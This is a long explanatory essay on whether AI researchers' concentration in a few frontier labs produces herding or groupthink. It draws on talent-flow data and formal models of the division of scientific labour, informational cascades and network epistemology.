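# Research homogeneity and groupthink when AI researchers are concentrated in a few labs

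## What it means for AI researchers to think alike

Research homogeneity is similarity among researchers in their methods, questions, background or beliefs, whatever its cause. It has drawn attention in artificial intelligence because a few frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models, employ many of the leading researchers and build their models in much the same way. Critics say the labs are following one another, while defenders reply that the labs agree because the approach works. Both may be right, since a method can be good and still attract people who never examined it.

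The approach at issue uses neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. A training procedure gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the desired ones. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Scaling means improving these models mainly by increasing their size, their training data and the computing power used on them. For several years, each major model used far more data and computing power than the one before, and the gains were so regular that people in the field spoke of scaling laws, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

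Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, which is a separate goal from making them capable. Researchers can think alike about either goal or both, and the consequences of a shared mistake differ. If every lab has overrated scaling, investors lose money and a better method arrives late. A hidden flaw in an alignment technique that every lab relies on would be present in every leading system at once.

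### The dispute

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, helped establish scaling there, and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that scaling had taken up all the attention, so that "everyone started to do the same thing", and that the field now had more companies than ideas. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a similar complaint about a "herd effect" in *AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd' is marching into a dead end*, a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next.

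In the same article Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tracks the performance of AI models, answers that progress is not slowing and that language models keep taking on new tasks. The labs also have their own measurements. Microsoft AI (2026) describes "a simple scaling approach" for its model MAI-Thinking-1, in which experiments guide each change to the model's design and data. The company also built its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good outputs, to produce "sustained log-linear climbs", meaning that each time training is multiplied by a given factor, performance improves by roughly the same amount. A team that sees such a curve rise has a reason to continue that does not depend on what other labs are doing. But the curve only compares more training with less, so it does not show how a different method would have done with the same money.

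Both sides have a financial interest in the dispute. Sutskever and LeCun run companies that appeal to investors because they are doing something different, and the large labs have committed enormous sums to the current approach. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, took a position between them in the DT Next article. He doubts that language models lead to true intelligence but finds them increasingly useful in lucrative work such as programming, and he regards LeCun's newer methods as unproven.

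### How concentrated the researchers are

Companies make most leading AI models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies working without university partners produced 87 (91.6%) of the 95 models from 2025 that the research group Epoch AI judged notable. Universities on their own produced one. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, together about 44% of the list. Epoch chooses the models by hand, for technical advance, historical importance or number of citations, so the list covers prominent models, not all models.

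Most published AI research, by contrast, comes from universities, which wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, against 11.5% for companies. Among each year's 100 most-cited papers, the number from industry alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, although Google, with joint papers included, still tied with Stanford University for first place at seven each. The fall may mean that university work has gained influence, or that companies publish less of what they know. The second explanation seems to me too easy to overlook in citation counts.

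Papers are an imperfect guide to what people inside the labs are trying. Eighty of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. When Patel asked Sutskever how a model might learn as efficiently as a person, Sutskever said that he had opinions but that circumstances made them hard to discuss.

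Most new AI PhDs go to companies, though the share has fallen in the last few years. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) report that 21% went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. In the United States and Canada the share peaked at 77% in 2022, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*. By 2024 it was 62.75%, with 31.59% going to academia, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The number of graduates rose 22% over those two years, so companies hired about as many in 2024 as in 2022, and the growth went to universities. Some of those who start in universities leave later. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five top-ranked research institutions move to industry.

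Hiring from other firms has also become more concentrated in AI, but from a low starting point. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records to trace job moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top tenth of recipient firms took 55.8% of the people who left AI jobs for another firm in 2010, and 73.0% in 2022. For people leaving other kinds of jobs, the share stayed near 83%, so AI hiring was still less concentrated in 2022. The leading firms in AI also changed more often. In the United States, 72.6% of the most central firms in the network of AI job moves kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the network for other jobs.

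Li and colleagues identified AI jobs by keywords in titles and descriptions, so these results describe a broad workforce, with Walmart and General Motors among the ten most central American firms. Their data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The newest figures on the people who build frontier models come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies in August 2026. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, Nolan reports, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and within a day the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Two colleagues from AlphaFold, Jumper's protein-structure project, soon followed Jumper.

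Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. The ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was almost 11 to 1. Still, most people hired in the previous two years stayed, with retention rates of 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the frontier of AI development "deeply insular" and finds that prominent technical staff seldom stay long at one organisation. It also reports that people drawn to safety research have tended to go to Anthropic or to new ventures, while commercially minded colleagues stayed at OpenAI or returned there. Such sorting would make each lab more uniform internally and less like its competitors. Counting job moves therefore does not show whether they have spread one outlook across all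 the labs or concentrated different outlooks in different labs.

### Ten teams, one method

Suppose ten teams must each write a program to read handwritten addresses, using either method A or method B. All ten choose A. Two teams independently tested both methods on their own samples and found that A made fewer errors. Two ran no tests and chose A because they had heard others were choosing it. In two more, several members doubted A, but the group was close, its leader favored A, and nobody wanted to spoil the agreement. Two teams have leaders who studied under the same professor, who taught A and never mentioned B. The last two preferred B, but their employer had already bought machines that run only A.

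All ten teams are homogeneous in method, which is all that a count of adopters shows. The teams that ran tests have reached a warranted consensus, meaning that their agreement is best explained by the evidence and that they judged it at least partly independently. The teams that followed the news are herding, which means they chose the approach because others did, so each further adopter adds little new evidence. The teams with silent doubters show groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for faulty group decisions caused by cohesion and the wish for unanimity. The other four teams are alike because of shared teachers and machines, without any copying or pressure to agree.

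An outsider might read the ten choices as ten separate judgments that A is better, when only two teams compared the methods. The teams' reasons also affect how they would respond if B improved. The teams that test would discover this by testing again, and the followers would switch once enough others had. The teams with the wrong machines would stay with A until somebody paid for new machines. Still, the eight teams that never tested A are using the better method, and the followers avoided having to run a test.

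Everyday usage blurs these terms. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, uses "groupthink" to describe Meta's scramble to match OpenAI, but copying a competitor is herding. To establish groupthink, we would need to know how Meta's managers reached the decision and whether people kept their doubts to themselves. LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, had been voicing his doubts for years.

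A field is a monoculture when nearly all the effort goes into one approach and alternatives barely survive, whatever the researchers' motives. A warranted consensus can produce one as readily as herding can. The ten teams would form a monoculture if nobody else worked on B. According to OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, the danger is that a defect is later found in the dominant design when no substitute is ready. The essay also acknowledges that concentrating on one design may be efficient, because fewer people spend time on dead ends.

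### Three questions for every case

When AI researchers agree, the questions are therefore how similar their thinking is, whether the evidence justifies that similarity, and whether their concentration in a few organisations caused it.

AI researchers can think alike in some respects and differ in others. LeCun's early research laid the groundwork for the language models he now criticises, so he shares a technical background with their builders but rejects their forecast. Two labs may also use the same training method but disagree about its risks. Secrecy makes labs harder to compare, because outsiders see finished products and selected papers and may miss experiments that would make the labs look more varied.

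Whether researchers were justified in agreeing depends on what they could have known at the time, not on whether they turned out to be right. It also depends on how independent their evidence was. If five labs each find that scaling is effective, but the same people carried the same results and habits from one lab to the next, those findings amount to less than five separate confirmations.

Causation is the hardest of the three to establish. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun thinks the labs poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare models, until none can risk a different approach. The Chinese labs complicate his point about engineers. Fortune (2026) observed that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had built models competitive with those of the leading American labs without competing for the same pool of talent. These Chinese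 labs also build large language models, so labs can adopt the same method without sharing staff. But they could read American papers, so their choice was hardly independent.

A common cause could also explain the similarity that critics attribute to concentration. The OECD essay points to graphics processors, which were designed for computer games but happened to make neural networks much cheaper to train. Without them, it suggests, other techniques might have prevailed. The lower cost would have drawn researchers towards neural networks even if they had been spread across many small labs. Tracking whether people with unusual ideas keep them after joining or leaving a large lab would give better evidence on causation.

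## Why a field may gain from backing more than one approach

Researchers who all read the evidence correctly can still do badly as a group if they all act on it in the same way. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) illustrates this with eighteenth-century chemists, who had to choose between the phlogiston theory, in which burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on April 23, 1787, when an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the better-supported theory, all of them work on phlogiston that morning and on Lavoisier's chemistry once the news has spread. Each chemist is being reasonable, but anyone directing the whole profession would want people working on both theories when the evidence is so evenly balanced.

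Kitcher accepts that a chemist can believe one theory and work on another, but he doubts that this removes the problem. Someone who only wants to reach the truth herself should work on the theory she thinks is true. Working on the weaker theory makes sense once she considers what everyone else is doing. His historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, yet Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the idea, which later prevailed. Kitcher thinks their persistence was good for geology, even if it was unreasonable of du Toit.

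### Two methods and a fixed number of people

Kitcher's model simplifies the problem to a choice between two methods of finding the structure of a molecule. Each method has a ceiling, which is its chance of success with unlimited effort. Adding people moves the chance towards the ceiling, and in the simplest version the first few people add the most. With *n* people, a method with ceiling *p* succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *k* measures how quickly effort pays off. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can succeed, so the group's chance is the sum of the two. If *N* people are available, the best number to put on the stronger method is

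*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Dividing the group is therefore best whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. Dividing it makes sense if the group is large, effort pays off quickly, or the two ceilings are close.

Suppose, for example, that method A has an 80% chance of being workable and method B a 30% chance. Each researcher has a 30% chance of getting a workable method to succeed, independently of the others. With *n* researchers each, A succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.7^*n*) and B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.7^*n*). Unlike in Kitcher's model, both methods can succeed, and the success of one is independent of the success of the other.

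Ten researchers who all choose A have a 0.777 chance of solving the problem. The tenth contributes only about 0.010 of that, because the other nine have already done most of what can be done with A. Alone on B, the same person would have a 0.09 chance of success. That success matters only if the other nine fail, which happens 23% of the time, so working on B adds about 0.021. Moving a second person to B raises the group's chance to 0.792. Moving a third lowers it to 0.787, so eight and two is the best split.

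The gain is less than one and a half percentage points, hardly enough to justify much worry about ten people who agree. It grows or disappears as the numbers change:

| Situation | Everyone on A | Best split | Chance with best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, ceilings 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.777 | 8 and 2 | 0.792 |
| Thirty people, same ceilings | 0.800 | 18 and 12 | 0.858 |
| Ten people, ceilings 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.486 | 6 and 4 | 0.611 |
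| Ten people, ceilings 0.5 and 0.4, at most one method workable | 0.486 | 5 and 5 | 0.749 |
| Ten people, ceilings 0.8 and 0.3, B workable only if A is | 0.777 | 10 and 0 | 0.777 |

Backing more than one approach helps most when the favoured approach is uncertain, the alternative is nearly as good, and the field has more people than the favoured approach can use. It also helps more when the methods would fail for different reasons. In the last row, B can never succeed where A is unworkable, so taking people off A only slows the work. Similarly, two AI systems with different designs would do little to protect the field if both relied on the same mistaken assumption.

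### Competing for credit

Nobody directs most scientific fields, so Kitcher asked whether self-interest could divide the labour instead. His selfish chemists want a prize, and everyone working on a successful method has an equal chance of winning it. In the ten-person example, if all ten work on A, each expects 0.078 of a prize. Someone who switches to B expects 0.09, so one person switches. A second person would expect only 0.077 on B, compared with 0.085 on A, and so stays. With nine people on A and one on B, the group has a 0.789 chance of success, which is higher than if everyone had chosen A, the more promising method.

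Science's priority rule gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, treats the rule as a way to divide researchers among projects. He argues that it works especially well where a second success, such as discovering the same structure again, brings society little benefit.

Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme he called Marge, which rewards researchers according to how much they raise their own project's chance of success. In the example, under Marge, four people would work on B and six on A, for a total chance of success of 0.773, which is lower than if the group were not divided at all. Marge does worse because it rewards people for improving B's chances even in cases where A would have succeeded anyway. Sharing the credit within each method keeps more people on the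 stronger one, and Strevens saw this as the advantage of the priority rule.

But these calculations let each successful method earn its own credit. If there is only one prize, and a coin toss decides who was first when both methods succeed, someone alone on B expects 0.055 of the prize, less than the 0.078 from staying on A, so nobody moves. With ceilings of 0.5 and 0.4, the ten still divide six and four, which is the best split. A race for credit can therefore support an alternative that is nearly as promising as the favourite, yet leave nobody working on a long shot that one or two people should be trying.

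Strevens (2013) later considered, in *Herding and the quest for credit*, how the priority rule might itself leave one research programme with far too many people. *Novelty versus Replicability* separately argues that the defence of the rule assumes findings hold up when others repeat the work, yet the rule gives researchers little reason to repeat it. If a claimed success may be false, a second team on the same method is worth more than these calculations suggest.

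The models also assume that researchers know a great deal. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested two such assumptions by simulating 500 scientists who chose between an easier and a harder project under the Marge scheme. The projects had the same ceiling and reward, but the harder one needed more people to reach that ceiling. When every scientist could see what all the others were doing, they divided themselves well between the projects. Muldoon and Weisberg then limited how far each scientist could see in a simulated space, where seeing everyone required a range of about 24 units. At 12 units or fewer, most scientists chose the easier project, and below seven units all of them did. Scientists who could not see how many others were on the easier project overestimated what they would add by joining it.

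The other assumption is that everyone agrees on each project's chance of success. When Muldoon and Weisberg let opinions about difficulty vary, between 1% and 12% of the 500 scientists chose the wrong project, usually the easier one. In a group of 50, about 17% wrongly chose the harder project. Disagreement therefore does not reliably divide effort usefully between projects.

Secrecy at AI companies limits what researchers can see of other labs' work. A researcher who does not know that four other labs are running the same experiment cannot choose a different one to avoid the overlap. People who change employers may bring some knowledge of what their previous lab was working on, so the job moves that make labs more alike could also help them avoid repeating one another's work.

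### One employer or several

Concentration has an advantage here, because a research director with authority over all ten people could assign eight to A and two to B. The two on B would not need to be selfless or eccentric, since their salaries would not depend on B's success.

The case for backing more than one approach is stronger in larger groups. With ceilings of 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, a group of seven or fewer should put everybody on A, because each person still adds more there than they would on B. If two rival labs employ five people each, both directors will therefore choose A, even if each wants only to maximise the lab's own chance of solving the problem. Together the labs then have a 0.777 chance, while a single lab of ten could have reached 0.792 by assigning some of its people to B. The rivals may also repeat each other's work, which lowers the chance further. If both unknowingly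 ran exactly the same experiments, their combined chance would be 0.666, the same as for one lab of five.

Kitcher found another advantage in large groups. Some methods achieve almost nothing until enough people work on them, so the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose 100 researchers can work on two such methods, which each need 40 people to reach their maximum chances of success, 0.5 and 0.4. The best arrangement puts at least 40 people on each. But if all 100 begin on the stronger method, each expects 0.005 of the prize, and anyone who leaves alone expects less than 0.001, so nobody leaves. If ten people leave together, each expects about 0.006, so they gain by moving. Kitcher concluded that laboratory heads who can move their whole staff to another method make a field more flexible. If a method also needs expensive equipment, a large employer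 may be the only one able to start it.

All this assumes that the director knows the odds. If the director of the ten researchers estimated B's ceiling at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the best plan on paper would be to assign everyone to A. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that true odds exist. They argue that a method either rests on sound assumptions or does not, so a figure such as 0.3 can only express somebody's opinion. Concentrating researchers under one employer therefore improves the division of labour if the director's judgment is good, but if it is bad, one person's mistake decides what everybody works on. With many employers, an approach that one director rejects may find support elsewhere.

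### Why firms neglect alternatives

Companies also have to make money, and the most profitable way to divide research effort may not be the one most likely to solve the problem. Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, studied firms that could improve either a product people buy now or one they may want later. His motivating example is the car industry, which for decades put nearly all its research into petrol vehicles even though it was widely known that alternatives would one day have a large market.

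In Acemoglu's model, inventors invest too little in alternatives to today's product because competitors soon overtake them. An improvement to today's product earns money at once, but an improvement to an alternative earns nothing until buyers switch, and by then a competitor has probably built on it to make something better. Society benefits from the competitor's work, but the original inventor does not, because patents let later inventors build on earlier ideas without paying for them.

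In the two-period version of the model, a scientist divides her time between the current technology and the alternative. Faster progress by others makes early work on the alternative more useful to society but less profitable for her. In one example, her chance of improving either technology equals the square root of the share of time she gives it, there is a 50% chance that buyers will switch, and each improvement raises quality by 20%. If there is a 50% chance that someone else will overtake her work, she does best for herself by giving the alternative 4% of her time, but the share that maximises the total value of output is 11%. If the chance of being overtaken rises to 90%, her own best share falls to 0.2% and the socially best share rises to 12%.

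If nobody could overtake the scientist, she would make the same choice as society would. A firm secure in its position therefore has more reason to develop alternatives than one in a close race. But a few labs that quickly overtook one another would neglect the alternative much as many small firms would, so having few firms does not by itself prevent the neglect. In his full model, Acemoglu also finds that this neglect slows long-run growth only if switches between technologies are frequent enough.

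Researchers who disagree with the market can correct some of its neglect of alternatives. They may be unusually good at working on an alternative, expect the switch to it sooner than others do, or just prefer the work. Acemoglu points out that a profit-making employer would push them back towards the current product, though society would be better off if they followed their own preferences. He sees this as a possible reason to have universities and independent laboratories. The effect of concentrating researchers in AI companies would then depend on how much freedom they keep after they are hired.

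Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, found that firms can crowd into the same problems even if inventors receive the full social value of what they invent. Their model concerns which problem to work on, while Kitcher's concerned which method to use on a single problem. In their example, two researchers can work on a problem worth 3 or one worth 1. One person working on a problem solves it with probability 3/8, and two together solve it with probability 1/2. In the second of two rounds, both researchers work on the more valuable problem still unsolved.

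If both begin with the valuable problem, their work is worth 2.50 in total on average. If they begin on different problems, it is worth about 2.55. But the one who took the lesser problem would expect about 0.90, compared with 1.25 for joining the race on the valuable one, so both join the race. Each ignores that entering the race reduces the other's chance of winning, and ignores part of the benefit of leaving the valuable problem for later, when both can still work on it. In one calculation, Hopenhayn and Squintani assumed many problems of varying value and no chance to move between them, and found that the best allocation could be worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one.

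Patents do not solve this problem, because they reward solutions but give nobody ownership of the unsolved question. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising the less profitable lines of research. Their result depends on a fixed supply of researchers, on firms knowing in advance what each solution would be worth, and on each extra researcher adding less to a project than the one before. Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus built a more general model (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution, 2017) in which firms choose inefficient research both because they race towards easy projects and because they capture only part of the value of their inventions.

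Merging rival firms would solve only part of this problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani describe related work by Moraga-González and colleagues in which a merger reduces the firms' excessive investment in the more profitable project but leaves them investing too little in the one society needs more. If one AI company replaced five, it would have less reason to fund the same project five times, but no new reason to pay for work whose benefits go mostly to others, such as some safety research.

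### Searching without a map

Kitcher's chemists know what they are looking for and which methods they could use. Most research is less orderly. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) modelled scientists who have to discover which approaches are worth taking. They represented a research topic as a landscape in which each position is an approach, meaning a particular combination of questions, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. The height of each position is the importance of what a scientist would learn by taking that approach. Scientists start on flat ground and don't know where the hills are.

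Weisberg and Muldoon simulated three kinds of scientist. Independent scientists ignore everyone else and are guided only by whether their own results improve. Followers favour approaches that others have already tried, and mavericks avoid them. A population of followers did worse than one of independent scientists, and a population of mavericks did far better than either. Mavericks also made followers more productive when the two were mixed, and Weisberg and Muldoon judged such mixtures ideal for many areas of research.

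Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, identified errors behind the model's conclusions. They argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best way to search, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown any benefit from dividing the labour. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, observed that if mavericks do so well, the model implies that everyone should be one, leaving no labour to divide. She traced this to implausible modelling choices. In her own landscape model, a mixture of explorers and followers does bring benefits, though with a restriction.

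The idea that a field needs both kinds of scientist therefore has some support, but none of these models establishes the right proportion, so a lab could not use them to decide how many unconventional people to hire. The original simulations described each approach by only two coordinates, whereas real research would need many, and they assumed that all scientists agree about which results are important.

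### When different thinkers help

A theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 appears to offer a more general argument for variety. It concerns people who take turns improving a solution until none of them can improve it further. Suppose that three designs for a program score 1, 2 and 3 points. Ann can turn the 1-point design into the 3-point one but cannot improve the 2-point design. Ben can turn the 2-point design into the 3-point one but cannot improve the 1-point design. If they start from a design chosen at random, Ann averages 2.67 points alone and Ben averages 2.33. Two people who think exactly like Ann still average 2.67, while Ann and Ben together always reach 3.

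Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a team drawn at random from a large pool will outperform a team of the individually best people. The proof assumes that nobody ever makes a solution worse, that nobody can find the best solution from every starting point, and that somebody in the pool can improve any solution short of the best. The pool must also be so large that the top scorers are all copies of the single best person, and the random team must be big enough to include every way of thinking.

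In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem has almost no content beyond these conditions. If someone can always improve on a solution short of the best, a team with all the available abilities will obviously reach the best one. The theorem cannot show that real teams meet the conditions, and the members of a real team of top researchers are not copies of one another.

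Her objection does not undermine the example of Ann and Ben, where the benefit clearly comes from Ben being able to continue where Ann is stuck. Whether a new colleague would help an AI lab in the same way depends on what that person can see that the others miss. Someone from the same university who distrusts the lab's favourite method may add far more than someone from another country or discipline who has learned the same methods.

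## How close contact among researchers can mislead a group

A colleague who notices something others have missed helps the group only by acting on it, and may reasonably decide not to. The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents another, developed independently. In an informational cascade, people who have seen what others chose do best to make the same choice, whatever their own evidence suggests. Careful people can therefore herd even if they have no wish to conform.

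### Following the people in front

Suppose researchers choose one at a time between methods A and B. A is better, but at first nobody has a reason to favour either. Each researcher runs a private test that points to the better method 70% of the time. Each also sees which methods the earlier researchers chose, but not their test results. Anyone who thinks the methods are equally promising tosses a coin.

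Clara goes first and follows her test, so David can infer her result from her choice. If his test agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both choose B, and then Elena's test favours A. She knows that Clara's test favoured B and that David's probably did, though he may have tossed a coin. Even after counting her own result, she should give B a 57% chance of being better, so she chooses B. She would have chosen B whatever her test showed, so Felix, who comes next, learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same decision as Elena did, and so does everyone after him.

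Clara and David both choose A with probability 0.595 and both choose B with probability 0.195. In the other 21% of cases they choose differently, their choices cancel out, and the next two researchers start afresh. The chance that the group eventually locks onto B is therefore 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 0.247. If each test is right with probability *p*, the general formula is

(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

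A researcher working alone would choose wrongly 30% of the time, so watching others helps a little. But 25 researchers who pooled their test results and followed the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Together the researchers have enough evidence, but most of it stays with the people who ran the tests. AI companies may be in a similar position, because a lab can see which methods its rivals adopt but often can't see the experiments behind those choices.

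A slightly better-informed leader can make the group wrong more often. If Clara's test were right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, David would defer to her even when his own test disagreed, and so would everyone after him. The whole group would then rely on one test and be wrong 29% of the time instead of 25%.

Cascades also break easily, because later followers add no evidence to that of the first few. In the example, one published result favouring A would be enough to make people consult their own results again, even if it came from a test that is right only 60% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, when private tests are right 75% of the time and no such results are published, the group has an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth person. The chance rises to 86% with an average of one published result along the way, and to 98% with ten.

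This fragility helps distinguish cascades from other kinds of conformity. When a group punishes dissent, or a method becomes more useful as more people adopt it, each new follower makes the pattern harder to break. So a simple cascade is unlikely to explain why a field would ignore good contrary evidence for years. Sunk investment or fear of disapproval would explain it better.

People in experiments behave only partly as the model predicts. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), the philosopher Kevin Zollman surveys the evidence and reports that groups do fail to use all the information their members hold. Some people trust their own evidence when the model predicts they will follow others, which gives those who choose later new information. Others treat late choices in a cascade as new evidence, which makes the problem worse. In one experiment, people did not always break a cascade even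 when they had evidence strong enough to justify it.

The model also assumes that no private test is decisive. Zollman notes that the group eventually reaches the right answer if people occasionally get results strong enough to outweigh everything that others have done.

### A thousand judgements that count as five

People do not have to copy one another to make the same mistakes. They may have learned from the same teachers or rely on the same flawed data. Statisticians describe the overlap by the correlation between two people's errors, written ρ. It is 0 when one person's error reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 when the errors always match. If *n* people make equally accurate estimates, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then averaging their estimates is only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

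*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Number of judgements | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

A thousand judgements correlated at 0.2 are therefore worth about five independent ones. Averaging cancels the errors each person makes alone but leaves the errors they share, so adding more people eventually barely helps. Another thousand judgements with the same correlation would raise the equivalent number of independent judgements from 4.98 to 4.99. Adding one equally accurate outsider, whose errors are independent of everyone else's, would raise it to 5.98.

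The outsider helps this much only if the group gives the outsider's opinion roughly a sixth of the total weight. In a simple average or a vote, one opinion among a thousand would change almost nothing. A lab could therefore hire somebody with an independent view and gain little if it gave that person's opinion the same weight as everyone else's.

The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration. Estimating the correlation between AI researchers' errors would require their separate judgements on many past questions whose answers are now clear. Agreement alone is not enough to estimate it, because researchers also agree when they are all correct.

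### When sharing results ends the search

Letting researchers see one another's evidence as well as their choices seems to be a remedy for cascades, but it carries its own risk when people must work on a method to learn about it. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) illustrates this with four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the familiar one. The researchers put the chance that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two optimists test the new treatment, while the other two continue with the old one, which yields no evidence about the new one.

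The new treatment is better, but each test has a 40% chance of suggesting otherwise, and there is a 16% chance that both tests do. If that happens and all four researchers hear both results, their estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. None of them now thinks it is probably better, so nobody tests it again, and the mistake becomes permanent. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56, and she would have run another test, which might have corrected the error.

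Unlike Elena, these researchers see all the evidence and interpret it correctly. They go wrong because their shared conclusion stops new evidence from arriving.

Something similar happened in medicine. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. His staining method did not show the relevant bacterium well. Most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and few took it seriously again until the late 1970s. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later revived it and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Each scientist could reasonably believe Palmer's study because it was large and careful, but the field was harmed because nearly all of them acted on it at once.

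To see how contact affects such mistakes, Zollman simulated groups of researchers using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each researcher begins with a random opinion about which of two methods is better. In every round, researchers use the method they favour, then revise their opinions based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. A run ends when everyone has given up the better method, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

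Zollman compared three patterns of contact. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each hears from two neighbours. A wheel adds one person whom everyone hears from, and in a complete network everyone hears from everyone else. Across 10,000 runs per group size, the cycle found the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was by far the fastest. When Zollman examined every possible network of three to six people, groups with fewer connections were again generally slower but more reliable.

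In a dense network, a run of unlucky results reaches everyone, whereas in a sparse one it discourages only a few people, and the others keep producing evidence that may win them back. When only one person in a group of six was still using the better method, a complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable sparse one to have nobody using it in the next round. The same danger doesn't arise when the new method is worse, because researchers who favour it keep testing it until the results discourage them.

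*Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* (Zollman, 2010) describes the successful groups as having "transient diversity", a period in which a community explores rival theories side by side for long enough to identify the best one and agree on it. The diversity has to end, because a group that never settles gets little use from what it has learned. Limited contact and stubborn researchers, who need a great deal of evidence to change their minds, can each keep a second method in use for a while. But when Zollman combined very stubborn researchers with sparse networks, groups were more likely to still be divided after 10,000 rounds.

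### How often does the danger arise?

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations under a much wider range of conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the better method had a success rate of 0.501, its rival had a rate of 0.5, and each researcher used a method 1,000 times per round. With ten researchers and a success rate of 0.51 for the better method, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was under two percentage points, and at 0.525 the advantage disappeared.

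The advantage also shrank in large groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100%. But the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network. Few fields would accept a hundredfold delay to avoid an error that occurs less than 1% of the time.

Limiting contact among researchers helps only when the problem is hard, meaning the methods are nearly equally good, the researchers are few and each round produces little data. Rosenstock and colleagues add that even then, there are better remedies than ignoring good evidence. Some researchers can keep exploring the less promising method, or the field can demand more data before it drops a method. In related models where researchers often try the method they think is worse, close contact improves the results.

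*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* nevertheless finds the same principle behind many other ways of improving group decisions, including habits that slow people down and errors in passing on information. Experiments with people also lend some support. In several that Zollman's survey describes, groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when their members could see less of one another's work.

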